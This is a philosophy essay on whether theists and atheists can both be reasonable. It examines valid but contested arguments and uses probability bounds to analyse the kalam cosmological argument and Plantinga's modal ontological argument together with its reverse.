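# Can Theists and Atheists Both Be Reasonable When Their Arguments Rest on Disputed Premises?

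## What it means for both sides to be reasonable

Theism is the belief that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator exists, and atheism is the belief that no such being exists. Each side has logically valid arguments with premises that some informed people accept and others doubt. Whether people on both sides can be reasonable in their beliefs is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. This question is separate from whether God exists, so a theist and an atheist could agree on the answer.

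In September 2020 a newcomer to The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion board, proposed a quick route to a tolerant answer. DPKING (2020), in *The Reasonableness of Theism/Atheism*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A person may reasonably hold any belief that has valid, if inconclusive, arguments in its favour.
2. Theism and atheism both have such arguments.
3. Therefore a person may reasonably hold either.

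The poster used "inconclusive" to mean that the arguments leave people divided, because each side keeps finding objections to the other's premises. The examples for theism were cosmological arguments, which reason from the existence of the universe to a cause, and the fine-tuning argument, which starts from physical conditions that suit life. The examples for atheism were the problem of evil and the problem of hiddenness, which holds that a loving God would make himself more evident than he has. DPKING expected critics to attack step 2, and some did; one replied that theism has no valid arguments. The argument's mistake is in step 1, though, and step 2 is easy to defend.

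### Why validity is not enough

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid even though both premises are false, because if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true too.

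Anyone can produce a valid argument for any claim whatever. Here is one for theism:

- Either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5.
- 2 + 2 is not 5.
- Therefore God exists.

An "either–or" statement is true only if at least one of its halves is true. The second premise rules out one half, so the other must be true. An atheist can replace "God exists" with "God does not exist", and the argument is still valid. It would also be valid with the conclusion that the moon is made of green cheese. If a valid argument were enough to make a belief reasonable, every belief and its denial would be reasonable.

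The example adapts one from *God, Freedom, and Evil* by the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga (1977), who used the sum 7 + 5 = 14. Plantinga remarked that the argument proves nothing, because nobody would accept its first premise without already accepting its conclusion. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that God exists and a credence of 0 that 2 + 2 = 5. Their credence in "either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5" should be 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, the same as their credence that God exists. Their credence in the corresponding premise of the atheist's copy should be 0.7, the same as their credence in atheism. Neither argument can raise anyone's confidence in its conclusion, since the premise is never more credible than the conclusion.

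DPKING might reply that the aim, as stated in Step 1, was only to show that the belief is reasonable, not to prove it true. But the same problem arises for reasonableness, as the philosopher Graham Oppy points out in *Natural Theology* about Plantinga's example. Someone who doubts that belief in God is rationally acceptable will doubt, for the same reason, that the first premise is rationally acceptable.

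Asking for sound arguments, as another participant in the forum did, would not help either. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true. Theism and atheism therefore cannot both have sound arguments. Exactly one of the two arguments about 2 + 2 is sound, the theist's if God exists and the atheist's if not. But the person relying on the sound argument would have no better reason for their belief than the person relying on the other. Both need some reason to accept their premises.

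### Contested premises

The arguments DPKING had in mind are better than these toy examples because their premises have some appeal of their own. These premises are also contested, meaning that some informed and careful people accept them while others reject or doubt them. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, this is normal for philosophical arguments. Mathematical proofs start from axioms that the whole field accepts, and the natural sciences start from shared observations, but philosophical arguments for large conclusions almost always contain a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. The opponent denies it, works out what else this requires, and ends up with a more refined version of the old view. Chalmers calls the outcome "sophisticated disagreement".

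Logic alone will not end such an exchange. Pryor notes in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, a guide for philosophy students, that anyone who rejects an argument's conclusion has to find fault with its reasoning or one of its premises. An atheist who grants that a theistic argument is valid must therefore hold that at least one of its premises is false, and a theist must say the same of a valid argument for atheism.

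The fact that a premise is contested does not show that nobody can reasonably believe anything on the strength of it. Chalmers argues that many people may know such a premise to be true even though others deny it, and that the premise may have support that does not depend on the conclusion. "Either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5" has no support of that kind. The number of doubters also settles little by itself. A participant in the forum thread objected that many people reject the evidence for global warming without thereby making the matter unclear, and DPKING conceded the point. How good a premise is depends on the reasons for and against it. Step 1 therefore needs rewriting: a person may reasonably hold a belief if it follows from premises that the person has good enough reason to accept. This version is much more plausible, but it makes step 2 hard to establish, since someone would now have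 to examine the premises on both sides.

### Belief, disbelief and suspended judgement

Someone who considers whether God exists can believe that God exists, believe that God does not exist, or suspend judgement. Suspending judgement takes more than lacking both beliefs. McGrath observes in *Being Neutral* that a rock has no beliefs either way, yet it would be strange to call the rock neutral. People who suspend judgement about whether God exists are agnostics, in the most common sense of the word.

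Most philosophers define an atheist as someone who holds that there is no God, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) recommends this definition. Several people in the forum thread insisted that atheism is merely the absence of belief in God, which is also a widespread and legitimate usage. On that looser definition, an agnostic counts as an atheist, and showing that the arguments for God are weak would be enough to show that atheism is reasonable. The stricter definition makes atheism a claim that needs support, as theism does.

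Credences allow finer distinctions than the three attitudes do. Two theists may both believe in God, one with a credence of 0.99 and the other with 0.8. There is no agreed threshold for how high a credence must be to count as belief, though it seems to be some way above 0.5. Someone who thinks God's existence is slightly more likely than not can therefore properly decline to call that belief.

### Reasonable in what sense?

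Theism and atheism contradict each other, so one side is wrong. If both sides are reasonable, a reasonable belief can be false. The epistemologist Richard Feldman (2007), in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, suggests that ancient peoples may have been justified in thinking the earth was flat, given the evidence they had. True beliefs can also be unreasonable. The textbook *The New Critical Thinking* gives the example of a person who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. Some of the resulting beliefs would be true, but only by luck.

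Saying that "reasonable people can disagree" is appealing in large part because "reasonable" can mean several things. Feldman sets aside four of these meanings.

"Reasonable" sometimes describes a person's general character. An honest person may tell an occasional lie, and a reasonable person may hold an occasional unreasonable belief, so two reasonable people can disagree even when one of them is being unreasonable on that question. It is easy to slip into this sense of the word. On a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, the Christian philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2015) called atheist and Muslim colleagues just as reasonable as himself, in that they have intellectual integrity and have thought about their convictions for at least as long as he has. This praises the colleagues without assessing how well their evidence supports their beliefs.

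People also call a belief "reasonable" when it is free of obvious blunders. Many theists and atheists would meet this standard, but so would people whose beliefs rest on subtle confusions or a misreading of the evidence. Feldman thinks the standard is far too lenient, and that people who call their opponents reasonable usually mean to give them more credit than that.

A belief can also be reasonable because it is useful. Feldman imagines a hostage and a neutral reporter who have the same thin evidence that the captors will let the hostage go. The hostage is more likely to survive if he is optimistic, so he has a practical motive for optimism that the reporter lacks. One might call his belief reasonable for that reason, even though he has no better evidence for it than the reporter does. Theism may likewise help some people live well, and atheism may help others, but neither benefit would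 be evidence about whether God exists.

Finally, an action can be reasonable when the matching belief is not. Suppose two travellers on their way to an important meeting reach a fork that their map does not show, and they cannot find out which road is right. One goes left and the other goes right. Both choose sensibly, because standing still would be worse than taking either road. But neither has any reason to believe that the chosen road is the right one, so both should suspend judgement about that. They have no similarly neutral option when deciding what to do. Feldman allows that the choice between a religious and a secular life may resemble the fork, because people have to live somehow, on limited information, and no one should blame them for choosing. That would make their way of life reasonable without making the matching belief reasonable.

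DPKING's post groups some of these together when it suggests that, once reason permits either view, people choose a side on the basis of "experiences, intuitions, desires, or perceptions". Desires, as in the hostage example, are not evidence for a view, but experiences and perceptions may be. If they are, they help determine which view is reasonable in the first place.

Feldman is concerned with the evidential sense of "reasonable", which this report will use from here on. A belief is reasonable in this sense when the believer's evidence adequately supports it, whether or not the belief is true, useful or well-intentioned. Evidence includes arguments, observations and other people's reports, and arguably also how things seem to the believer on reflection. Support varies from person to person and comes in degrees. "Adequately" is vague, and no one has a formula for how much support is enough.

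Even so, under this definition no single assessment of the evidence can make both theism and atheism reasonable. A person's credences in the two should add up to 1, so evidence that warrants 0.8 for theism warrants only 0.2 for atheism. If a theist and an atheist are both reasonable, then either they have different evidence or the same evidence allows more than one reasonable assessment, and philosophers disagree about whether it ever does. Oppy distinguishes what reason requires from what it permits, and if a body of evidence required belief in God, an atheist who had that evidence would be unreasonable. A theist and an atheist with the same evidence can both be reasonable only if it permits either belief and requires neither.

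### Peers, and three questions

Reasonable disagreement is easy to understand when people have different evidence. In an example of Feldman's, two people see a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. One goes to bed, and the other stays up and hears a later forecast of dry weather. They wake with opposite beliefs about the day's weather, and both are reasonable. The puzzle is whether both can still be reasonable if they disagree after sharing their evidence. To isolate this question, epistemologists consider epistemic peers, people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and relevant information.

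The word "roughly" matters in that definition because exact peers are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight factors that affect how well placed someone is to judge a question, including background knowledge, bias and time spent on it, and two people will almost never match on all of them. Some philosophers therefore count people as peers if they are equally likely to be right, even if their strengths differ. The rarity of exact peers may not matter much, because a theist and an atheist often have no good way of telling which of them is the better judge.

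The dispute raises three questions. Can a theist and an atheist both have reasonable beliefs? Can each think the other's belief is reasonable? And can one be more reasonable than the other, even when both are reasonable enough?

Feldman asks the first two questions about peers who have fully discussed their evidence, and he doubts that the answer to either is yes. But the answers could differ, because an onlooker might see that both parties have good support for their beliefs while each party sees only a mistake in the other's. Rowe (1979), in *The problem of evil and some varieties of atheism*, gave a well-known affirmative answer to the second question from the atheist side. He defended "friendly atheism", the view that God does not exist but that some informed people are nevertheless justified in believing that he does. Taliaferro comes close to a theist's counterpart, but he adds that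 each side must also hold that the other's reasons do not defeat its own.

Ordinary believers may care most about the third question. Taliaferro was answering a reader who thought theism more reasonable than atheism, granted that atheists can have good reasons, and wondered whether it was rational to hold both views. On the evidential definition, the two views are at least consistent, because evidence can support beliefs to different degrees. Two people's evidence can be good enough for their opposite beliefs without being equally good.

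## The kalam argument: what premises that are only plausible can support

The rewritten step 1 allows a belief that follows from premises the believer has good enough reason to accept. The kalam cosmological argument is a convenient place to try this out, because it is short and obviously valid, and many people find both of its premises plausible. It takes its name from the Arabic word for a tradition of Islamic theology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument* recounts, the theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) argued that the world must have had a beginning, and therefore a cause, because a series of past events cannot go back for ever. The reasoning reached medieval Christianity through Bonaventure. The American philosopher William Lane Craig revived it in the 1970s, and Miller (2014), in *A Bayesian formulation of the kalam cosmological argument*, sets out Craig's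 version:

1. If something begins to exist, it has a cause.
2. The universe began to exist.
3. So the universe has a cause.

The conclusion does not mention God, so Craig adds further arguments about what the cause is like. He argues that whatever created space and time must exist outside both and be extremely powerful. He also gives three arguments that the cause is a person. The best known is that a timeless, impersonal cause would have produced its effect timelessly too, so only a free agent could bring about a universe with a beginning. Miller notes that even if all of this succeeds, it leaves out the moral character of the cause. A cruel creator would fit the description as well as a perfectly good one, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that the God of theism exists.

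### Does everything that begins have a cause?

Craig gives several reasons for the causal premise. One is the old principle that nothing comes from nothing. He also asks why, if universes can appear without a cause, horses and plates never do. Finally, he points to our constant experience that things that begin have causes.

Koons, in *Grim Reaper Kalam Argument*, offers a reason that is harder to dismiss. Bertrand Russell raised the possibility that the universe simply appeared five minutes ago, complete with our memories of a longer past. Nobody takes this seriously, but no observation could rule it out, since everything would look the same either way. Koons thinks we can reject it only if we accept, before looking at any evidence, that things do not begin without causes.

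The main doubt is whether the causal premise extends from everyday things to the universe. When a plate or a horse begins to exist, matter that was already there takes a new form, and there was a time before it happened. On Craig's account, the universe began with no earlier matter or time, and nobody has experience of a beginning like that. De Cruz and De Smedt (2017), in *Cognitive foundations of argumentation in natural theology*, find that arguments of this kind draw on intuitions about causes that appear early in childhood and guide our expectations in everyday situations. This helps explain why the causal premise seems obvious, but it is no particular reason to trust the premise about the beginning of the universe. Hume attacked the causal principle in the eighteenth century, along with the idea that causation is a necessary connection between things.

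Physics gives some further reason to hesitate about the causal premise. According to *Chronology violation and the Cosmological Argument*, whether the premise holds depends on the overall shape of space and time. In some shapes that the equations allow, a path can loop back into its own past, and an object on such a path could obey every physical law without having a cause for existing. The laws of physics therefore do not guarantee the premise, but this does not show that it is false, since no one has evidence that our universe contains such loops.

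Koons's argument has less force against a moderate doubter. Such a person can think that uncaused beginnings are possible but so improbable that Russell's five-minute universe deserves no attention. They might give the causal premise a credence of 0.9, or perhaps 0.6 if they think the universe is where an exception would be most likely.

### Did the universe begin?

In the lecture *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 9)* (Reasonable Faith, 2023), Craig grants that this is the more controversial premise and defends it with two scientific and two philosophical arguments.

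The scientific arguments for a beginning start from the expansion of the universe, which points back to a hot, dense state a finite time ago, and from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that a closed system runs down. An infinitely old universe should have run down already. But the evidence of expansion reaches only as far back as the dense state, and physicists have models of what may have come before it. *Compatibilidad del Argumento Cosmológico Kalam con la Ciencia Contemporánea* (2023) cites models of cosmic inflation, a very rapid early expansion, to argue that current physics supports neither premise. That conclusion leaves open whether the universe had a beginning.

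Craig gives two philosophical arguments that the past is finite. The first is that an actual infinity of things cannot exist. The second is that even if one could, it could not be completed by adding members one at a time, which is how an infinite past would have had to form. Critics reply that a past without a first moment has no starting point infinitely long ago from which anything had to reach the present, since every past event, however remote, is a finite time ago.

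Much of the recent debate concerns a paradox that José Benardete devised and Koons has turned into an argument for a finite past. Imagine that the past has no first year, and that on every New Year's Day a different "grim reaper" inspects a wall and paints a mark on it if it is blank, but otherwise leaves it alone. Marks never fade, and only reapers make them. The wall must have a mark today, because this year's reaper would have painted one if no earlier reaper had. But no reaper can have painted it, because the previous year's reaper would not have left the wall blank. So the wall has a mark that only a reaper could have made but no reaper made, which is impossible. Since each reaper's task is easy, Koons concludes that the contradiction must come from the infinite past.

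Schmid and Malpass defend a simpler diagnosis in *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*. The story combines a series that has no first member with a rule that each member acts only if no earlier one has. These conditions contradict each other, so the story is impossible whatever the truth about time. Similarly, no village barber can shave all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves, since he could neither shave himself nor fail to, but this is no evidence that villages are impossible. Defenders of Koons's conclusion object that some mysterious force would then have to stop the reapers from each carrying out an easy task.

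Some of the objections are especially awkward for theists. *The End is Near* (Schmid 2024) examines versions of the paradox that run forwards in time and threaten to rule out an endless future, which many theists expect to have. Schmid and Malpass also criticise a "patchwork principle" that Koons relies on. Roughly, the principle is that if several situations are possible separately, a single world could contain them all side by side. They argue that this would allow a world of nothing but pointless suffering, which a theist might think God's existence makes impossible. In *Defending the Grim Reaper*, Koons (2022) doubts that theists must rule out such a world. Gel's *In God We Trust* nevertheless argues that theists should not find the paradox argument persuasive.

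Theists can give up the second premise without giving up theism. *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) notes that Thomas Aquinas thought God could have created a world without a beginning, although faith taught that the world had one. An atheist can also accept that the universe began. People's views on the premises do not simply follow from their views on God, which is part of why the argument is worth having.

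### Craig's test for a good argument

Suppose a reader has weighed all this and finds each premise somewhat more likely true than false. For many years Craig taught that this was enough. In *Apologetics Arguments*, Craig (2010) explained that a good argument must be valid and have true premises, each more plausible than its denial. A correspondent had sent him an objection that was circulating online, which said that if two premises each have a probability of 0.6, multiplying them gives 0.36, so the conclusion seems more likely false than true. Craig called such objections "worthless" and answered that multiplying the premises is a fallacy, and that the probability of the conclusion "doesn't even enter the picture".

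Craig was right that 0.36 is not the probability of the conclusion, but the objectors were right about his test. The blog post The Secular Frontier's *William Lane Craig's Logic Lesson* (2016) gives a simple counterexample with a die:

- The first roll will not be a five or a six.
- The second roll will not be a five or a six.
- Therefore neither roll will be a five or a six.

Each premise has a probability of 2/3, so each is more plausible than its denial, and the argument is valid. Yet the probability of the conclusion is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is less than a half.

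Craig changed his mind, and in *Deductive Arguments and Probability* (2016) he credited the change to an article by Timothy McGrew and John DePoe, *Natural Theology and the Uses of Argument* (2013), and some correspondence with McGrew. McGrew gave the example of a lottery in which a thousand tickets are on sale and exactly one will win. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. Craig's revised test therefore applies to the premises together. For an argument to guarantee that its conclusion is more likely true than not, it must be more likely than not that *all* its premises are true.

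The rewritten step 1 needs the same correction, because someone may have good enough reason to accept each premise of an argument individually without having good enough reason to accept all of them together.

### The lowest credence a valid argument allows

A person's credences in the separate premises set a minimum for how likely it is that all of them are true, but don't determine the exact probability. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, derives this minimum from elementary probability. Let a person's doubt about a claim be 1 minus their credence in it, so a credence of 0.9 leaves a doubt of 0.1.

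- In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The doubt about the conclusion therefore cannot be greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
- That probability cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. The sum includes every way in which a premise could be false, and it counts some of them twice if two premises could be false together.
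- The doubt about the conclusion therefore cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises.

For an argument with premises A and B and conclusion C, this means:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B))]

Edgington gives a physical model for readers who dislike algebra. Take a matchbox of length 1 and two matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid end to end, the matches measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. The length of each match represents the probability of a premise, and the overlap represents the probability that both premises are true.

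By this rule, a reader who has a credence of 0.9 in each premise of the kalam argument has doubts that add up to 0.2, so her credence that the universe has a cause must be at least 0.8. Another reader has a credence of 0.6 in each premise. His doubts add up to 0.8, so his credence in the conclusion need only be at least 0.2. This lower bound constrains him very little, since he could consistently think it very likely or rather unlikely that the universe has a cause.

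Someone can consistently find both premises more likely than not and have a credence of only 0.2 in what follows from them. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state a companion theorem: if an argument needs all of its premises, then the minimum is a credence that someone could consistently have. An everyday example comes from Craig's correspondent in 2010, with numbers added here. Suppose that it rains on six days in ten, and that the neighbour's dog is outside on all four dry days but on only two of the wet ones. On a randomly chosen day, the probability of rain is 0.6, and so is the probability that the dog is outside, but the probability of both is 0.2.

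A reader of the kalam argument could be in the same position. Suppose he divides his credence among three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence | Everything that begins has a cause | The universe began |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe never began and has no cause | 0.4 | True | False |
| The universe began without a cause | 0.4 | False | True |
| The universe began and has a cause | 0.2 | True | True |

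The causal premise is true in the first and third rows, and the universe began in the second and third, so each premise has a probability of 0.6. Both premises pass Craig's original test for this reader, yet he consistently thinks that the universe probably has no cause. We would expect roughly this opinion from a naturalist who is unsure whether the universe had a beginning but fairly sure that nothing outside it caused it.

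### What the figure of 0.36 means

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives the probability that both premises are true, provided that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one would not change the probability of the other. The two rolls of the die are independent, but the rain and the dog are not. The premises of the kalam argument are not independent either for the reader in the table. If he became convinced that the universe began, his credence in the causal premise would fall from 0.6 to 1/3, because he would then have to take seriously the possibility that the universe is an exception to that premise.

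Craig himself has made a mistake on this point. In *Probability and Faith* he told a reader with a credence of 0.6 in each premise that the conclusion must be at least 36% probable. That minimum assumes the premises are independent, and without that assumption it falls to 20%.

Even when the premises are independent, 0.36 is only the minimum probability of the conclusion, because a conclusion can be true when an argument for it has a false premise. The universe might have a cause even if it never began, as in Aquinas's example of a world that God created without a beginning. It might also have a cause even if some other things begin without one. The probability of the conclusion is therefore the probability that both premises are true plus the probability that the conclusion is true and at least one premise is false. Suppose a reader gives 0.36 to both premises being true, and thinks the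 universe is as likely as not to have a cause if at least one of them is false. Her credence in the conclusion should be 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.68.

Miller therefore rejects both Craig's original test and the philosopher Stephen Law's suggestion that the probability of a conclusion is found by multiplying the probabilities of the premises. In *What makes a good argument?*, Lewis shows that Law's suggestion is absurd, because it would let anyone make God's existence improbable by inventing a valid argument for it with very unlikely premises.

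### Longer arguments

Small doubts matter more as an argument gets longer. In a comment on a blog post by exapologist (2011), *Quote for the Day*, a reader called Jake applied Craig's original test to a heap of sand. Start with a pile of 1,001 grains and add a thousand premises of this form:

- If 1,001 grains are a pile, then 1,000 grains are a pile.
- If 1,000 grains are a pile, then 999 grains are a pile.

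The premises continue this way down to a single grain. Each is far more plausible than its denial, because taking away one grain never seems to turn a pile into something else. Yet together they imply that one grain of sand is a pile. The probability rule explains how this can happen. If the doubt about each premise is only 0.001, the doubts about a thousand premises add up to 1, and the minimum credence in the conclusion is 0. The heap is also a famous puzzle about vague words, and philosophers disagree about which premise is at fault, or whether any single one is. However that is settled, the argument passes the test and its conclusion is absurd.

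The kalam argument has only two premises, but the full case for God needs more. The post that Jake was commenting on quotes the philosopher Wes Morriston, who supposed in a debate with Craig that arguing for a personal creator requires four independent premises, each with a two-in-three chance of being true. The probability that all four are true is then (2/3)⁴, or just under 0.2. Morriston asked whether anyone would trust a ladder with four rungs if there were about an 80% chance that at least one would break. This is a fair way to judge how much support this one argument provides, but it doesn't give the probability that God exists, since God could exist even if one of the premises were false.

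The minimum also falls for the reader with credences of 0.9. Suppose she adds two premises, that if the universe has a cause then the cause is a person, and that such a person would be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. If she gives each of these 0.9 as well, her doubts add up to 0.4, so the argument guarantees a credence in theism of at least 0.6 and no more. Craig would say that her credences are too low. He regards the causal premise as virtually certain, so the minimum for "the universe has a cause" would almost equal the credence that the universe began, which he puts well above a half.

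He also points out that several weak arguments may together make a strong case. In Lewis's example, two separate arguments for the same conclusion each have two premises with a probability of 0.6. If all the premises are independent, each argument has a 0.36 chance of having only true premises, and the chance that at least one argument does is 1 − (0.64 × 0.64), or about 0.59. So two arguments that are each inadequate alone could make the conclusion more likely than not.

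But an atheist can do the same. If two arguments for atheism also have premises at 0.6, the same calculation gives atheism a probability of at least 0.59. The probabilities of theism and atheism then add up to at least 1.18, which is impossible because they cannot exceed 1 in total. A person who finds the premises on both sides mildly plausible therefore has to lower some of those credences or recognise that the premises are not all independent and that some count against others. Oppy makes a related complaint about cumulative cases in *Arguing about Gods*. He argues that showing a claim to be probable given a carefully selected part of the evidence is of little interest, because what matters is how probable it is given all the evidence.

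### When is an argument a success?

Craig said that his original test followed George Mavrodes, whose *Belief in God* appeared in 1970. Mavrodes thought of proof as relative to a person. An argument proves its conclusion to someone only if it is sound and that person knows it is sound, without having to infer any of the premises from the conclusion. The same argument can therefore prove its conclusion to one person but not to another who lacks the relevant knowledge. This standard is much more demanding than finding each premise more plausible than its denial. Theists and atheists also cannot both meet it, since only one side can have sound arguments. But reasonable belief does not require knowing that a premise is true.

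Other philosophers have set standards for arguments that depend on whether an audience accepts the premises. Plantinga at first wanted arguments about God to start from premises that are obviously true and that nearly everyone accepts. He later conceded that no philosophical argument of any consequence meets that standard, and that it therefore matters less than he had thought that theistic arguments don't meet it (Dougherty and Rickabaugh 2017, *Natural Theology, Evidence, and Epistemic Humility*).

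Peter van Inwagen proposed judging an argument by an imagined debate instead. An ideal advocate presents the argument to ideal agnostics, who are fully rational and have no opinion on the question, while an ideal opponent argues against it. The argument succeeds if it can convert the agnostics, so it doesn't fail just because real listeners are stubborn or biased. Van Inwagen used the test to argue that the argument from evil fails, but he also concluded that *no* philosophical argument for a substantial conclusion passes. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* remarks that this makes the failure of the argument from evil much less interesting, and suggests looking for a standard that allows degrees of success. For example, an argument that moved the agnostics' credence from 0.5 to 0.6 would not convert them, but would still give them some reason to accept its conclusion.

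Oppy's standard is stricter still. When a claim is known to have been controversial for a very long time, he counts an argument for it as successful only if it *ought* to persuade everyone who has not yet accepted the claim, including committed opponents as well as agnostics. Oppy admits that this standard is very hard to meet, but he prefers it to any view that would have him call an argument successful when he does not accept its conclusion. It also fits his view that arguments are for bringing other people to revise their beliefs reasonably. If an argument is valid, it is a mistake to accept all its premises and reject its conclusion, but someone who reasonably doubts a premise does not make that mistake.

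The kalam argument fails this standard if even one informed person can reasonably have a credence of 0.6 in each premise. That person need not believe that the universe has a cause, let alone that God exists. An opponent who is confident that the universe has no cause may even reject one of the premises for that reason.

### Belief without success in argument

An argument that fails Oppy's standard can still make it reasonable for the person using it to believe its conclusion, because the standard concerns what other people ought to conclude. Suppose someone clearly remembers locking the office at six, and reasons that whoever came in at seven must have had a key. That person has good reason to believe the conclusion, even though a colleague who suspects the door was left open need not be persuaded.

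David Alexander makes a similar point against van Inwagen. He argues that on van Inwagen's account, an ideal advocate could never base a view on a philosophical argument, and every agnostic should remain an agnostic forever. Van Inwagen could avoid the first result by allowing that an advocate may have support that the agnostics lack for the premises. But then the advocate's failure to convert them would not prove that the advocate's own belief is unreasonable.

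If the reader's credence of 0.9 in each premise is reasonable, it is also reasonable for her to have a credence of at least 0.8 that the universe has a cause, and a lower credence would be inconsistent. But her support for the premises must not come from the conclusion. If she is confident that everything that begins has a cause only because she already believes that God made the universe, the kalam argument gives her no more reason to believe its conclusion than "either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5" gives her to believe in God.

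The comparison with the locked office is imperfect because most of the evidence for the kalam premises is public. Both readers can study the expansion of the universe and the paradox of the reapers. But even after reflection, it may seem more evident to one reader than to the other that nothing can begin without a cause. If such impressions count as evidence, the readers have slightly different evidence, and credences of 0.9 and 0.6 might both be reasonable. If they do not count, both readers can be reasonable only if the shared evidence permits more than one credence. Oppy thinks it does, because reasonable people may start from different prior beliefs. Someone who disagrees will say that at least one reader has misjudged the premises, even though neither has made a mistake in logic.

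## The modal ontological argument and its reverse

Ontological arguments try to establish by reason alone that God exists, whereas the kalam argument draws on physics as well as puzzles about infinity. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first ontological argument in the eleventh century, reasoning from the idea of a being than which nothing greater can be conceived to the existence of that being. Plantinga admits in *The Ontological Argument* that Anselm's reasoning looks at first like "a parlor puzzle or word magic". Plantinga's own version, published in 1974, is easier to assess. Apart from a definition and a rule of logic, its only premise is that it is possible that God exists. That sounds harmless, but so does the premise that God might not have existed, which leads by similar steps to the conclusion that there is no God.

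### Possibility and necessity

People easily confuse two senses of the word "possible". If asked whether 8,051 is prime, most people would say that it is possible, meaning that nothing they know rules it out. The second sense, which philosophers call metaphysical possibility, concerns how things could have been, regardless of what anyone knows. In this sense it is impossible for 8,051 to be prime, because it equals 83 × 97 and could not have been otherwise.

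Philosophers often explain this sense in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways everything could have been. The actual world is one of them. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. Plantinga describes a man who plays tennis badly in the actual world but wins Wimbledon in another. His winning is possible but not necessary, whereas 83 × 97 = 8,051 is necessary.

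Plantinga calls a being *maximally excellent* in a world if it is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect in that world, and *maximally great* if it is maximally excellent in every possible world. He argues for a maximally great being, which would exist in every possible world, since nothing can be all-powerful in a world where it does not exist. The definition covers every possible world because, as Stacey (2023) explains in *Modal Ontological Arguments*, how great a being is depends partly on how it would have fared if things had been different. A God who might have been feeble, or might not have existed, would be less great than one for whom neither was possible.

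This is a stronger idea of God than theism requires. Richard Swinburne, a prominent Christian philosopher, denies that God exists in every possible world, so neither the argument nor its reverse is about the God he believes in.

The argument also needs a rule from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In the system called S5, what is possible and what is necessary are the same in every possible world, so a claim that is necessary in one world is necessary in all of them. Most philosophers accept S5 as the right logic for metaphysical possibility.

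### From possible existence to actual existence

With the definition and the rule in place, the argument is short:

1. It is possible that there is a maximally great being. In other words, at least one possible world, W, contains such a being.
2. By definition, that being is maximally excellent in every possible world. So in W it is a necessary truth that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect being exists.
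3. By S5, whatever is necessary according to W is necessary according to every world, including the actual one.
4. Whatever is necessary is true. So an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect being actually exists.

Anyone who accepts the definition and S5 has to accept the conclusion or reject the first premise. The definition alone doesn't establish that God exists, because it leaves open whether any world contains a being that fits it. The first premise is that some world does, which is a much stronger claim than it sounds. If unicorns are possible, at least one world contains a unicorn, but if a maximally great being is possible, every world contains one. Stacey points out that a consistent story about a world with a God in it is therefore not enough to support the premise, because that God might be missing from other worlds and so not be maximally great.

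### The reverse argument

The reverse argument keeps the definition and the logic and changes the premise:

1. It is possible that there is no maximally great being. In other words, at least one possible world, V, contains no such being.
2. If any world contained a maximally great being, every world would, including V.
3. So no world contains one, and there is no maximally great being in the actual world.

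Oppy remarks that nearly every ontological argument for a god closely resembles arguments against one. The modal argument and its reverse differ only in their possibility premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* calls it "intolerably arbitrary" to prefer one of these premises to the other without further reason. Philosophers call this the symmetry problem, and a reason that would solve it a symmetry breaker.

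### What follows for credences

Consider someone who is certain of the definition and of S5. The argument shows that if a maximally great being is possible, it exists. The converse is also true, since whatever exists is possible. The two claims are therefore true in exactly the same circumstances, and this person should have the same credence in both. By the same reasoning, their credence that there might have been no such being should equal their credence that there is none. In symbols, where G is the claim that a maximally great being exists:

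P(possibly G) = P(G)

P(possibly not G) = P(not G) = 1 − P(G)

P(possibly G) + P(possibly not G) = 1

One person therefore cannot consistently consider both possibility premises more likely than not. The kalam argument imposes no constraint this tight, since a reader could assign a probability of 0.6 to each of its premises. But two people can accept different possibility premises. A theist might assign 0.8 to God's possibility and 0.2 to God's possible absence, while an atheist assigns 0.1 and 0.9.

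Many people would probably give each premise a credence of about 0.9 at first. They may be using "possible" to mean "true for all I know", and in that sense both premises can be correct, just as someone who has not checked can correctly say that 8,051 may be prime and that it may not be. But the arguments require metaphysical possibility. People who meant possibility in that sense have to lower at least one of their credences, and logic alone does not determine which. Stacey reports that the claim that God is possible loses much of its intuitive appeal once one accepts the rest of the argument.

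Doubts about S5 loosen the constraint a little. Suppose someone is certain of the definition but has a credence of only 0.9 in S5. By the rule for adding doubts, their credence that God exists can be up to 0.1 lower than their credence that God is possible. Their credences in the two possibility premises can add up to at most 1.1, so they can have a credence of 0.55 in each, but not 0.6.

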